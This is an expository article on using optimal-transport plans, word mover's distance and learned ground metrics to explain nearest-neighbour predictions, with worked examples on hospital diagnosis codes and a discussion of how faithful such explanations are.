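# Optimal-transport plans as explanations of a model's predictions, and their limits when the cost is learned

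## Records as distributions and the transport plan between them

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Machine learning uses it to measure how different two records are. A record is one input that a model compares with another, such as a hospital admission, a document or an image. Each record consists of items, such as an admission's diagnosis codes or a document's words. The model treats each record as a distribution over its items and finds the lowest-cost way to move one distribution onto the other. The solution is a matrix called the transport plan, whose entries give the amount of each item in one record that goes to each item in the other.

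A transport plan shows which words or diagnoses in one record are matched to which in the other. Because people can read these pairs, researchers have proposed transport plans as explanations of why a model counts two records as similar. Whether a plan does explain this depends on details of how it is computed.

### From a record to a distribution

Hospital staff attach standard diagnosis codes to each admission, perhaps one for heart failure and one for type 2 diabetes. The mass of an item, here a code, is its share of the record, and the masses in a record sum to one. If the two codes count equally, each has a mass of 1/2. In a record with ten equally weighted codes, each has a mass of 1/10, so the same diagnosis has less mass in a longer record.

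In text, the masses usually come from word counts. Werner and Laber (2019), in *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants*, use the document "John likes algorithms. Mary likes algorithms too." Of its seven words, "likes" and "algorithms" occur twice and get 2/7 each, while "John", "Mary" and "too" get 1/7 each. The distribution does not include word order or document length, so two copies of a document joined together have the same distribution as the original.

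For an image, the items can be pixels, patches or colours. In a colour histogram, the items are colours, and the mass of each colour is the fraction of pixels that show it. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives images, documents and single cells as examples. For a single cell, the items are genes, and the mass of each gene is its share of the cell's gene expression.

The masses don't show which items are alike, so a ground distance is also needed to measure how far apart two items are. For words, this is usually the straight-line distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words after training on a large body of text, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. For pixels it can be the displacement across the image, and for colours the difference in shade. Designers can fix the ground distance in advance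 or have the model learn it from labelled data, as in *Supervised Word Mover's Distance*. Either way, the cost matrix C usually contains the distances between the items of one record and the items of the other, and C_ij is the cost of moving one unit of mass from item i to item j.

The masses are also a design choice. *Word Rotator's Distance* (Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2020) weights each word by the length of its embedding vector, because content words tend to have longer vectors than words such as "of" and "the".

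### The transport problem

Write a_i for the mass of item i in the first record and b_j for the mass of item j in the second. The entry T_ij of a transport plan is the mass of item i that the plan matches to item j. The transport problem is to

minimise Σ_ij T_ij C_ij

over all matrices T that satisfy

- T_ij ≥ 0 for every pair of items,
- Σ_j T_ij = a_i for every item i of the first record,
- Σ_i T_ij = b_j for every item j of the second record.

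The first condition rules out negative shipments, which could push the total cost below that of any real movement of mass. The second requires each row of T to send out exactly the mass of item i. The third requires each column to deliver exactly the mass of item j. The plan must therefore assign all of an item's mass to items in the other record, even if none of them is a good counterpart.

Many matrices meet these conditions. T_ij = a_i b_j always does, and it spreads each item over all the items in the other record in proportion to their weights. This plan rarely has the lowest cost. Peyré proves that it is optimal only when all admissible plans have the same cost.

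Suppose admission A has codes for heart failure and diabetes, with mass 1/2 each, and admission B has codes for heart failure, chronic kidney disease and pneumonia, with mass 1/3 each. The table gives an invented ground distance for each pair of codes and the mass the optimal plan assigns to that pair.

| From A \ to B | Heart failure (1/3) | Kidney disease (1/3) | Pneumonia (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
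| Heart failure (1/2) | cost 0, mass 1/3 | cost 4, mass 0 | cost 5, mass 1/6 |
| Diabetes (1/2) | cost 6, mass 0 | cost 3, mass 1/3 | cost 8, mass 1/6 |

The plan moves 1/3 of the mass from heart failure in A to heart failure in B at zero cost, and 1/3 from diabetes to kidney disease. The remaining 1/6 on each code in A goes to pneumonia, the only code in B not yet filled. The total cost is 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3 + 1/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 8 = 19/6, or about 3.17, and pneumonia accounts for 13/6 of it.

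This lowest total cost is the transport distance between the two records, also called the Wasserstein distance or the earth mover's distance. Strictly, the earth mover's distance is the p = 1 case of a family of Wasserstein distances, which raise the ground distances to a power p and take the p-th root of the total. If the ground distance is a metric, the transport distance is too. It is zero only between identical distributions, it is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the sum of the two records' distances to a third record.

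The total cost and the constraints are linear in T, so the transport problem is a linear program that standard solvers can solve exactly. Peyré shows that for records with n and m items, at least one optimal plan has at most n + m − 1 nonzero entries. The plan in the example has four, the most this bound allows. Two records of 50 items each have 2,500 possible pairs, but some optimal plan uses at most 99 of them. This sparsity is a large part of why people can read a plan.

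### Potentials and the optimality rule

Every linear program has a companion, its dual, and for the transport problem the two have the same optimal value. The unknowns in the dual are one number per item, f_i for the first record and g_j for the second. These numbers are the dual potentials. The dual problem is to

maximise Σ_i a_i f_i + Σ_j b_j g_j

subject to f_i + g_j ≤ C_ij for every pair of items.

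Peyré reads the potentials as prices. Imagine a haulier who charges f_i per unit of mass collected at item i and g_j per unit delivered to item j. The constraint keeps the combined charge for any pair from exceeding the cost of moving the mass directly, and within that limit the haulier wants the highest revenue. (A price may be negative, as long as the sums respect the limit.)

For any admissible plan and any admissible prices, the cost of the plan exceeds the revenue by

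Σ_ij T_ij (C_ij − f_i − g_j).

Every term in this sum is nonnegative, so the sum is zero only when every term is zero. The plan and the potentials are both optimal exactly when the sum is zero. This gives the optimality rule that C_ij = f_i + g_j wherever T_ij is positive.

In the hospital example, these potentials pass this test: 0 for heart failure and 3 for diabetes in A, and 0 for heart failure, 0 for kidney disease and 5 for pneumonia in B. The four pairs that carry mass cost 0, 3, 5 and 8, which are the sums of their potentials. The two empty pairs cost 4 and 6, above their sums of 0 and 3. The revenue is 1/2 × 3 + 1/3 × 5 = 19/6, which equals the cost of the plan, so no plan has a lower cost. A pair whose cost equals f_i + g_j may still carry no mass.

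Potentials also measure how sensitive the transport distance is to changes in mass. If a small mass δ within admission B moves from kidney disease to pneumonia, the distance rises by 5δ, where 5 is the difference between the two potentials. Only such differences are meaningful, because adding a constant to every f_i and subtracting it from every g_j leaves the dual problem unchanged, and because masses sum to one, so an item can gain mass only if another loses it.

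Many systems add a term to the transport problem, weighted by a number epsilon, that favours plans that spread mass over many pairs. This entropic regularisation makes the plan unique and lets Sinkhorn's algorithm compute it fast, by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until their sums match the two distributions.

### From earthworks to documents

Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, in a memoir on moving soil from cuttings to embankments. In his version all the mass at one point goes to a single destination, so there may be no solution, for instance when one pile has to fill two holes. In the 1940s Leonid Kantorovich allowed mass to split, which led to the linear program above. Yossi Rubner, Carlo Tomasi and Leonidas Guibas applied the idea to searching image databases in 1998, and the optimal cost became known in computer vision as the earth mover's distance. In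 *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) applied it to text, with words as items and distances between embeddings as costs, and called the result the word mover's distance.

Their illustration uses two sentences that mean nearly the same thing but share no content words. In the first, "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois", while the second reads "The President greets the press in Chicago". Removing the function words leaves four words in each sentence, each with mass 1/4. The optimal plan pairs Obama with President, speaks with greets, media with press and Illinois with Chicago. The distance is 1.07, the sum of 0.45, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18. A sentence about a band giving a concert in Japan is further from the President sentence, at 1.63, although the two are equally distant from it by a plain count of shared words. When the first sentence is shortened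 to "Obama speaks in Illinois", each of its three remaining words has mass 1/3, which must be split among several words in the President sentence, and the distance rises to 1.30.

Breakdowns like these made the plan attractive as an explanation. Kusner and colleagues described the distance as "highly interpretable" because it can be broken down into a few distances between individual words. But their reported experiments tested accuracy, and they said they would like to explore interpretability in future.

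The accuracy came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new record the most common label among the k training records closest to it. The classifier has no other way to compare records, so *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* (2021) treats the choice of distance as crucial to its performance. With the word mover's distance, the classifier had the lowest error on six of the eight document collections that Kusner and colleagues tested, and its error averaged 0.42 times that of the same classifier on raw word counts.

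The k neighbours explain a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction, since a user can look them up and judge whether they resemble the new record. Kusner and colleagues call them an "interpretable certificate". A transport plan adds detail by showing which items make a neighbour near. But the vote depends on a plan only through its total cost, and for many training records the classifier doesn't need a plan at all. On some collections, a quickly computed lower bound on the distance was enough to discard up to 95% of the documents without solving a transport problem for them.

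### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still misdescribe the model, so *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the legal decision then rests on a process the model didn't use.

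Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers compare the words that an explanation highlights with words that human annotators marked, or they ask people for their judgement, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes. Neither method measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at telling good outputs from bad ones, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

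Matching "media" with "press" looks right to any reader of English, but that shows only that the match is plausible, not that it accurately describes the computation. A match can also look wrong and still be accurate. Yokoi and colleagues observe that the word mover's distance may match "noodle" with "snack" rather than with "pho", a kind of Vietnamese noodle. In the embedding they used, the straight-line distance from "noodle" is 3.39 to "snack" and 3.52 to "pho". Cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the vectors, reverses the order, with 0.58 for "snack" and 0.43 for "pho". A reader would call "snack" a poor match for "noodle", but a plan that contains this match correctly shows where the mass went under the straight-line cost.

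A transport plan is part of the model's computation, whereas many explanations come from a separate program run afterwards, and a defender of transport plans can count this as a strength. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. They cite attention weights, the numbers by which some language models weight their input words, which researchers took for built-in explanations until later studies cast doubt on them. The defence holds for the distance between two records, which an exact plan accounts for completely, given the cost matrix. But the prediction depends on more than that distance, including how the costs were obtained and how far away all the other records are.

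Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never be found, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Asking readers whether "media" goes with "press" fails this condition, because they would give the same answer whatever the classifier had done.

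## How a plan is read as the reason two records are close

Suppose admission A consists of diabetes with mass 0.6 and hypertension (high blood pressure) with mass 0.4. Admission B consists of diabetes with mass 0.2, kidney disease with mass 0.5 and hypertension with mass 0.3. For each pair of codes, the table gives an invented ground distance and the mass the optimal plan assigns.

| From A \ to B | Diabetes (0.2) | Kidney disease (0.5) | Hypertension (0.3) |
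|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (0.6) | cost 0, mass 0.2 | cost 1, mass 0.4 | cost 2, mass 0 |
| Hypertension (0.4) | cost 2, mass 0 | cost 1.5, mass 0.1 | cost 0, mass 0.3 |

The plan leaves a mass of 0.2 on diabetes and 0.3 on hypertension. It moves 0.4 from diabetes and 0.1 from hypertension to kidney disease, for a total cost of 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.55.

The dual potentials show that no plan has a lower cost. They are 1 for diabetes and 1.5 for hypertension in A, and −1 for diabetes, 0 for kidney disease and −1.5 for hypertension in B. The two potentials in a pair add up to its cost for the four pairs that carry mass, and to strictly less than its cost for the other two. Every optimal plan therefore puts no mass on those two pairs. The masses then determine the other four entries, so the plan is unique.

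### Matches, contributions and overlap

This table gives three quantities that could explain why A and B are close, and they don't highlight the same codes.

The entries T_ij show which items the plan matches. Yokoi and colleagues read them as an alignment between two texts, since a pair of items at a small distance is likely to get a large entry. But a large entry doesn't prove that two items are close, because its size also depends on how much mass is available. Diabetes is at distance zero from itself, yet the plan moves only half as much mass from diabetes to diabetes as from diabetes to kidney disease, because B has only 0.2 of its mass on diabetes.

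Each product T_ij C_ij is the contribution of one match to the distance. Diabetes to kidney disease contributes 0.40, or 73% of the total, and hypertension to kidney disease contributes 0.15, or 27%. Kusner and colleagues label the arrows in their drawing of the Obama and President sentences with these products. All the masses there are 1/4, so the match with the highest cost per unit also contributes the most. In the hospital example, hypertension to kidney disease has the higher cost per unit but contributes less, because less mass moves between them.

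The products add up to the distance, so they are a natural way to break it down. But they are an odd explanation of why two records are close, because they measure what keeps the records apart.

Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, argue that a plan on its own doesn't pinpoint what makes a distance high or low. In their example, a fluid flows through a bottleneck, which contributes most to the distance between the fluid's earlier and later positions, but this is hard to see from the plan. Their method gives each pair of points a share of the distance, and can then divide it among the features of the data. For the ordinary transport distance, with exponent p = 1, a pair's share is T_ij C_ij. With p = 2, the optimal plan between A and B stays the same, but the share of diabetes to kidney disease falls from 73% to 64%, because squaring gives more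 weight to the longer move from hypertension. Two models can therefore have identical plans but different breakdowns of the distance.

Adding up the products for each item gives a shorter summary, but the result depends on which record supplies the items. From A's side, diabetes accounts for 0.40 of the distance and hypertension for 0.15. From B's side, kidney disease accounts for all 0.55. Brunila and LaViolette (2021), in *WMDecompose*, compute such totals for words and report them in both directions. They compared posts from two Reddit forums, one for conspiracy theories and one for supporters of Donald Trump, in two periods about two years apart. A fall in the average distance between the forums would suggest that their language had become more alike, but an analyst could learn little from the average alone about which words were responsible. They also found that later work on the word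 mover's distance had mostly tried to make it faster, often by discarding the word-level terms.

The mass that the plan leaves in place at zero cost shows what the records share. Here that is 0.2 of diabetes and 0.3 of hypertension, or 0.5 in total. This overlap is probably closest to what people mean when they call two admissions similar. Finding it doesn't require a transport plan, since it is the sum, over all codes, of the smaller of the two masses. When the ground distance is a metric and p = 1, some optimal plan always leaves all of the overlap in place. For example, by the triangle inequality, sending A's hypertension to B's diabetes and A's diabetes to kidney disease can't cost less than leaving the diabetes in place and sending the hypertension to kidney disease.

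Squared distances break this rule. Suppose three codes are spaced one unit apart on a line. One record has half its mass on each of the first two codes, and the other has half on each of the last two. Leaving the shared second code in place means moving mass 1/2 over two units, at a squared cost of 1/2 × 4 = 2. Shifting all the mass by one unit costs 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The optimal plan therefore moves all the mass of a code that both records contain, and a reader who looks for shared codes among the zero-cost pairs will find none.

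### What an entry measures exactly

An entry of the plan also has a precise meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which codes belong together. Peyré proves that when the optimal plan is unique, T_ij is the derivative of the transport distance with respect to C_ij. If the cost between diabetes and kidney disease rises from 1 to 1.1, the distance between A and B rises by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, to 0.59. The plan itself doesn't change, because every alternative had a higher total cost, by a margin too large for this small increase to close.

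When an entry in the plan is zero, small changes in the corresponding cost don't affect the transport distance. For example, the transport distance between A and B stays at 0.55 when the cost between diabetes and hypertension rises from 2 to 3, and it changes only if that cost falls below 0.5. A zero therefore shows only that sending the two codes' mass elsewhere gives a lower total cost for this pair of records, and the model may still treat the codes as related.

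At exactly 0.5, the original plan still costs 0.55, but so does one that sends 0.1 from hypertension to diabetes and 0.5 from diabetes to kidney disease. If the cost between diabetes and kidney disease rises slightly, the original plan is optimal and the distance rises at a rate of 0.4. If that cost falls slightly, the other plan is optimal and the distance falls at a rate of 0.5. In general, as Peyré shows, the rate of change in any direction is the smallest rate that any optimal plan gives, counting falls as negative, and no single plan gives the derivative in every direction.

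Entropic regularisation removes such ties and makes the plan unique. The plan's entries are again derivatives, but of the regularised objective, which includes the entropy term as well as the cost of moving mass.

### What would happen if the record changed

The derivative property concerns costs, but people who receive an explanation are more likely to ask about the record, such as whether A would still be close to B if it had less diabetes in it. Removing diabetes from A more than doubles the distance, although a reader might expect it to bring the records closer because the product for diabetes to kidney disease makes up 73% of the original distance. With diabetes gone, hypertension has a mass of 1, of which 0.3 stays in place, 0.2 goes to diabetes at a cost of 2 and 0.5 goes to kidney disease at a cost of 1.5, so the new distance is 1.15.

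The products mislead here because they describe only the cost of A's mass where it is now. The dual potentials show how the distance changes when some of that mass moves to another diagnosis. In A the potential is 1 for diabetes and 1.5 for hypertension, so moving 0.1 of A's mass from diabetes to hypertension raises the distance by 0.1 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.05, to 0.60. In the optimal plan for the changed record, 0.1 of the mass sent to kidney disease now starts from hypertension, at a cost of 1.5 per unit instead of 1, which confirms the increase.

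Potentials can also cover codes that A doesn't yet have. A new item i gets the highest potential that the dual constraints allow, which is the minimum of C_ij − g_j over the items j of B. For kidney disease this is 0. Moving 0.1 of A's mass from diabetes to kidney disease lowers the distance by 0.1, to 0.45. In practice, a new code usually takes mass from all the others. If kidney disease enters A with a mass of 0.1 and the existing codes shrink in proportion, diabetes loses 0.06 and hypertension loses 0.04. The distance then falls by 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.12, to 0.43.

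These predictions are exact only over a limited range. Between A and B, they hold until 0.4 has moved from diabetes to hypertension, or 0.1 in the opposite direction. After that, mass moves between a different set of pairs and the potentials change. Under the original potentials, moving 0.2 from hypertension to diabetes should lower the distance to 0.45. The true value is 0.70, because A no longer has enough hypertension to fill B's share and some diabetes has to move at the higher transport cost. For a single pair of records, solving the transport problem again is easy and avoids the error. Potentials are more useful when there are many possible changes to check.

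*LAVA* (2023) uses them this way to value training data. It treats a whole training set as the record and each data point as an item, and compares the training set with a validation set. It uses the potentials to compute a calibrated gradient for each point, which predicts how the distance between the two sets will change as more mass shifts to that point. The prediction is local, so *LAVA* also considers how large a shift can be before the dual solution changes.

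*SAVA* (2024), a version for larger datasets, recommends bringing the sets closer by moving mass from points with large positive gradients to points with large negative ones. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) uses the same gradient with a clean validation set and treats high-scoring training points as noisy. For admission A, *SAVA*'s rule would cut hypertension before diabetes, although hypertension contributes only 27% of the distance.

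The terms a_i f_i and b_j g_j also add up to 0.55, but they can't be used to break down the distance, because only differences between potentials within a record are meaningful.

### From a distance to a prediction

A nearest-neighbour classifier has to choose between training records, so explaining its prediction for A also means explaining why B, at distance 0.55, is closer than the others. Suppose the training data contain B and another admission, E, with diabetes at 0.3 and hypertension at 0.7, and that B and E have different labels. The optimal plan from A to E moves 0.3 from diabetes to hypertension at a cost of 2 per unit, so the distance is 0.60. A classifier with k = 1 copies B's label because 0.55 is below 0.60.

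The plan between A and B contains only half of that comparison, so an explanation of the prediction needs both plans. If E had been at distance 0.50, the plan between A and B would have been the same, but the classifier would have given A the other label.

| | A to B | A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Mass left in place | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mass moved | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average cost per unit moved | 1.1 | 2 |
| Contribution of A's diabetes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
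| Contribution of A's hypertension | 0.15 | 0 |
| Distance | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Comparing the two plans shows that A has more in common with E, where 0.7 of the mass stays in place, but is nearer to B because the mass that does move has a lower transport cost. Diabetes in A favours B by 0.20 and hypertension favours E by 0.15, and the difference of 0.05 decides the label. A user who saw only the plan to B might instead conclude that the classifier chose B because both admissions include diabetes and hypertension.

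That margin is narrow. According to the potentials, moving mass from diabetes to hypertension in A raises the distance to B at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the distance to E at a rate of 2. The gap therefore closes at a rate of 2.5, and a shift of 0.02 makes both distances 0.56. Any larger shift of this kind, within the range where the potentials hold, gives A the label of E. A change in the ground distance could also reverse the order. The plan between A and B does not show how fragile the prediction is.

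The altered record is called a counterfactual explanation, an input close to the original that the classifier labels differently. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) study such explanations in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* because they think a list of neighbours is often not enough. When records have hundreds or thousands of features, the neighbours may be too complex for people to interpret. In one of their examples, a one-neighbour classifier correctly recognises a handwritten 4, and changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels changes the answer to 9. A user can learn more about the decision from those pixels than from the nearest training image.

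Barceló and colleagues also study sufficient reasons, which are parts of an input that guarantee its label whatever the rest contains. If records can contain only the three codes in the example, a diabetes mass of 0.6 is a sufficient reason for A's label, because B stays nearer than E however the other 0.4 is divided between hypertension and kidney disease. A hypertension mass of 0.4 is also sufficient. Neither fact can be determined from the plan to B. They prove their results for vectors under standard distances, not for transport distances, but the definitions apply to transport distances without change.

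With more neighbours, the prediction depends on a different pair of records. For two labels and an odd k, Barceló and colleagues picture a ball that grows around the new record until it contains (k + 1)/2 training records with the same label, and the prediction is that label. Leaving ties aside, the prediction therefore depends only on whether the (k + 1)/2-th nearest record with one label is closer to the new record than the (k + 1)/2-th nearest record with the other.

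Suppose the training data also include a record with E's label at distance 0.65 from A and one with B's label at 0.70. With k = 3, the nearest records are B at 0.55, E at 0.60 and the one at 0.65, so E's label wins by two votes to one. B is still the nearest record and its plan is unchanged, but the prediction has changed from B's label to E's. The deciding comparison is between the second-nearest records for the two labels, at 0.65 and 0.70, and neither of these is B or E.

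Kusner and colleagues let k go as high as 19 in their experiments. With two labels and k = 19, the prediction depends on which label's tenth-nearest record is closer. A system that shows only the plan for the single nearest record would then explain a distance that may have had little effect on the prediction. Showing all k plans is better, but it still leaves out the records that were just too far away to vote. With more than two labels, an explanation also has to compare the winning label with each of the others.

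### Why a plan is neither causal nor temporal

Because diabetes often damages the kidneys, "0.4 moves from diabetes to kidney disease" can easily be read as a description of how an illness develops. *Distilled Wasserstein Learning for Word Embedding and Topic Modeling* (2018), which applies optimal transport to hospital admissions, comes close to this reading. It illustrates its method with a plan between an admission with mild diabetes and one with severe diabetes. According to the caption, a large entry indicates that "it is easy to transfer diabetes to its complication like nephropathy" (kidney disease). The text adds that analysts want to know "the mechanism or the tendency" of such transfers.

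The only inputs to the transport problem are the masses in the two records and the costs between their codes, so it contains no information about mechanisms or time. A and B may belong to different patients, and B may be the earlier admission. With a symmetric ground distance, the optimal plan from B to A is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, so it moves a mass of 0.4 from kidney disease to diabetes. The original plan is therefore no better evidence that diabetes leads to kidney disease than that kidney disease leads to diabetes.

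The movement of mass does not represent a change in the patient, even when the two records are admissions of the same patient in chronological order. If the first admission has only a code for diabetes and the later one has equally weighted codes for diabetes and kidney disease, the mass on diabetes falls from 1 to 1/2, and the plan moves the other half to kidney disease. The patient still has diabetes, perhaps worse than before. The mass on diabetes fell only because the masses in a record must sum to one and there is now a second code.

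Dividing an entry by the mass of its row makes the mistake even easier to make. In the plan between A and B, 0.4 of A's 0.6 mass on diabetes goes to kidney disease. This is two thirds, which looks like the probability that a patient with diabetes will develop kidney disease. But if B had 0.3 on diabetes and 0.4 on kidney disease, the fraction would be one half. Unlike a medical risk, the fraction depends on the composition of the record that A is compared with.

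In some fields, a plan can represent real movement. Naumann and colleagues mention developing cells and chemical reactions, where researchers observe a population at separate moments but can't follow each member. Choosing the optimal plan then assumes that the population changed with the least total effort, which may be reasonable for particles in a fluid. For diagnoses, it would mean that patients' illnesses follow the lowest-cost route between codes, a claim that would need evidence from patients followed over time.

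## How the distance between items is learned

The plans in the hospital examples depend on invented distances between codes. The designers of a real system have to get those distances from somewhere, and a distance that suits one task can be wrong for another. Cuturi and Avis (2014), in *Ground Metric Learning*, use three images whose pixels have only four colours:

| | Dark red | Light red | Dark blue | Light blue |
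|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Second image | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Third image | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The first image shares 0.40 of its mass with each of the others, so the overlap doesn't show which is closer. Cuturi and Avis set the cost at 1 for a change of shade, 2 for a change of hue and 3 for both, which suits someone who sorts pictures by hue. The first image is 1.25 from the second and 0.72 from the third, which is also mostly red. (They print the equivalent of 1.20 for the distance to the second image, but the plan they show costs 1.25.) For someone who sorts by brightness, the cost could instead be 2 for a change of shade and 1 for a change of hue. The distances would then be 0.70 and 1.26, and the second image would be nearer.

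Cuturi and Avis argue that no single ground distance suits every task, even when the items are the same, and that an algorithm should choose the distance from data like any other parameter. *Supervised Word Mover's Distance* similarly argues that sorting documents by topic calls for a very different distance than sorting them by author.

### The plan as a gradient

Most of these methods start from labelled records. They define a loss, a number that is low when records with the same label are close together and records with different labels are far apart. Training then changes the costs in small steps to lower the loss.

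Each step requires the derivative of the transport distance with respect to the costs. The optimal plan provides it, because T_ij is the derivative with respect to C_ij when the plan is unique. If the costs depend on a parameter θ, the derivative of the transport distance with respect to θ is

Σ_ij T_ij ∂C_ij/∂θ.

Changing θ can also change the plan, but the change in the plan has no first-order effect on the total cost because the plan is already optimal. A training step can therefore treat the plan as fixed, adjust the costs, and then solve the transport problem again.

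Take admission A from the earlier example, at distance 0.55 from B and 0.60 from E. Suppose all three are now training records, and A has the same label as E. The nearest record to A then has the wrong label. A common loss for three such records is

max(0, distance(A, E) − distance(A, B) + 0.35),

which is zero only if E is nearer than B by at least 0.35, a margin that the designer chooses. The plan from A to E moves 0.3 from diabetes to hypertension. The plan from A to B moves 0.4 from diabetes and 0.1 from hypertension to kidney disease. These entries are the derivatives of the loss, with a minus sign for the plan to B. The table shows what happens if each step changes every cost by 0.1 times its derivative, in the direction that lowers the loss.

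| | Start | Derivative of the loss | After 2 steps | After 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, diabetes–hypertension | 2 | 0.3 | 1.94 | 1.52 |
| Cost, diabetes–kidney disease | 1 | −0.4 | 1.08 | 1.64 |
| Cost, hypertension–kidney disease | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Distance from A to E | 0.60 | | 0.582 | 0.456 |
| Distance from A to B | 0.55 | | 0.584 | 0.822 |

After two steps, E is nearer to A than B is. Training stops after 16 steps, when the loss is zero. Diabetes is then closer to hypertension than to kidney disease, although it started twice as far from hypertension as from kidney disease. This change came only from the labels of three admissions, not from medical knowledge. If A had had B's label, training would have moved the same costs in the opposite direction.

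### A separate distance for every pair

Cuturi and Avis learn the whole cost matrix, which has one number for each pair of items, from labelled records that draw on a fixed list of items. For each training record, their objective adds the transport distances to its k nearest records with the same label and subtracts those to its k nearest records with other labels. Minimising it favours costs that put each record close to neighbours of its own class and far from neighbours of other classes.

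The costs in the matrix must obey the rules of a metric, including the triangle inequality. They must also add up to one, because otherwise the algorithm could lower a negative objective by scaling up every cost.

At each step, the algorithm solves the transport problem for the relevant pairs of records. It adds the plans for pairs with the same label and subtracts the plans for pairs with different labels. It then subtracts a positive multiple of the result from the cost matrix and replaces the matrix with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. If two items exchange no mass in any of these plans, only this last operation can change their cost.

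The method finds a local minimum, so the result depends on the starting matrix. If all costs between different items start equal, many plans tie for the lowest cost, and the solver returns one of them arbitrarily. Cuturi and Avis found that the first steps from this start were often uninformative and temporarily made the objective worse.

The method was tested on 1,000 pairs of classes from Caltech-256, a collection of photographs. Each image was a histogram of 128 edge features, so the algorithm had to set 8,128 distances from only 60 training images. A nearest-neighbour classifier nevertheless made fewer errors on average with the learned distance than with three fixed distances or with those learned by two established methods. The average test error levelled off after about 200 steps and did not rise again, so it showed no sign of overfitting. On six larger tasks with text and images,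 the method matched or beat the best alternative. Training took about 900 seconds for 60 images, compared with 2 and 30 seconds for the two established methods.

### A linear map of the embeddings

A full matrix contains no distance for an item that was absent from training. *Supervised Word Mover's Distance* avoids this by learning a matrix L that transforms the word embeddings. If x_i and x_j are the embeddings of two words, the cost of moving mass between them is

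C_ij = ‖L(x_i − x_j)‖².

The matrix can stretch directions in the embedding space that help separate the labels and shrink the others. It applies to any word with an embedding, and its size does not depend on the vocabulary. The square root of this cost is a Mahalanobis distance, the straight-line distance after a linear transformation.

The loss imitates a nearest-neighbour classifier that chooses neighbours at random. For each training document, the classifier draws another document with probability proportional to exp(−D), where D is the transport distance between them. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the two have the same label, summed over all training documents. Having some close neighbours with the same label lowers a document's loss, even if the whole class does not form a single cluster. Distant documents have almost no influence, so the algorithm compares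 each document only with those nearby.

The derivative of the transport distance with respect to L is

2L Σ_ij T_ij (x_i − x_j)(x_i − x_j)ᵀ.

The plan determines how much each difference between two words counts in the update. Exact plans are slow to compute and may not be unique, so the algorithm uses entropically regularised plans instead.

The learned distance gave a lower nearest-neighbour error than the original word mover's distance on six of eight document collections. The largest drop was on medical abstracts, from 44.5% to 34.3%. The error stayed at 26.8% on posts from 20 online discussion groups and rose from 2.8% to 3.2% on academic papers. The paper suggests the rise may come from a poor starting point or the squared distances.

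Some of the improvement came before any training with transport plans. The algorithm first fits L using only the distances between the documents' average embeddings. On Amazon reviews, this first fit cut the error from 7.4% to 5.8%, and the later training did not reduce it further. On the medical abstracts, the error was 38.0% after the first fit and 34.3% after training with plans.

### Learned and altered masses

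*Supervised Word Mover's Distance* also learns a weight w_i for each word. If a_i is the word's original mass, its new mass is

w_i a_i / Σ_k w_k a_k.

The dual potentials give the derivative of the distance with respect to these weights. In each record, increasing a word's weight raises the distance if the word's potential is above the record's average and lowers it if the potential is below. A weight's total effect is the sum of its effects in the two records.

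The plan therefore connects the reweighted records, which can differ a lot from the originals. Suppose training gives kidney disease a weight of 3 and leaves diabetes and hypertension at 1. Admission A has no kidney disease, so its masses don't change, but those of B do:

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mass in B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Reweighted mass in B | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

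With the original costs, the optimal plan now moves 0.5 from diabetes and 0.25 from hypertension to kidney disease, and the distance rises from 0.55 to 0.875. The overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although neither patient's diagnoses have changed. A user who sees only the plan could conclude that kidney disease makes up three quarters of B's record. To prevent this, a display would have to show the original masses and the learned weights alongside the plan.

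In the 20 discussion groups, the words with the highest weights include "bike", "gun", "hockey" and "encryption", and the paper describes the top 100 as representative of the groups. But the top 100 also include "Keith" and "Rutgers". A name can help identify a group if that person or university often appears in its posts, even though the name has little to do with the topic.

A learned weight is the same in every document. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) object in *Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao Document Distance* that a word's importance should depend on the text it is compared with. Their distance lets a word's mass change during transport, at a penalty. In their example, they compare a text containing only "awful" with one whose five words each start with a mass of 0.20. The mass on "sad" rises to 0.47, and that on "restaurant" falls to 0.09.

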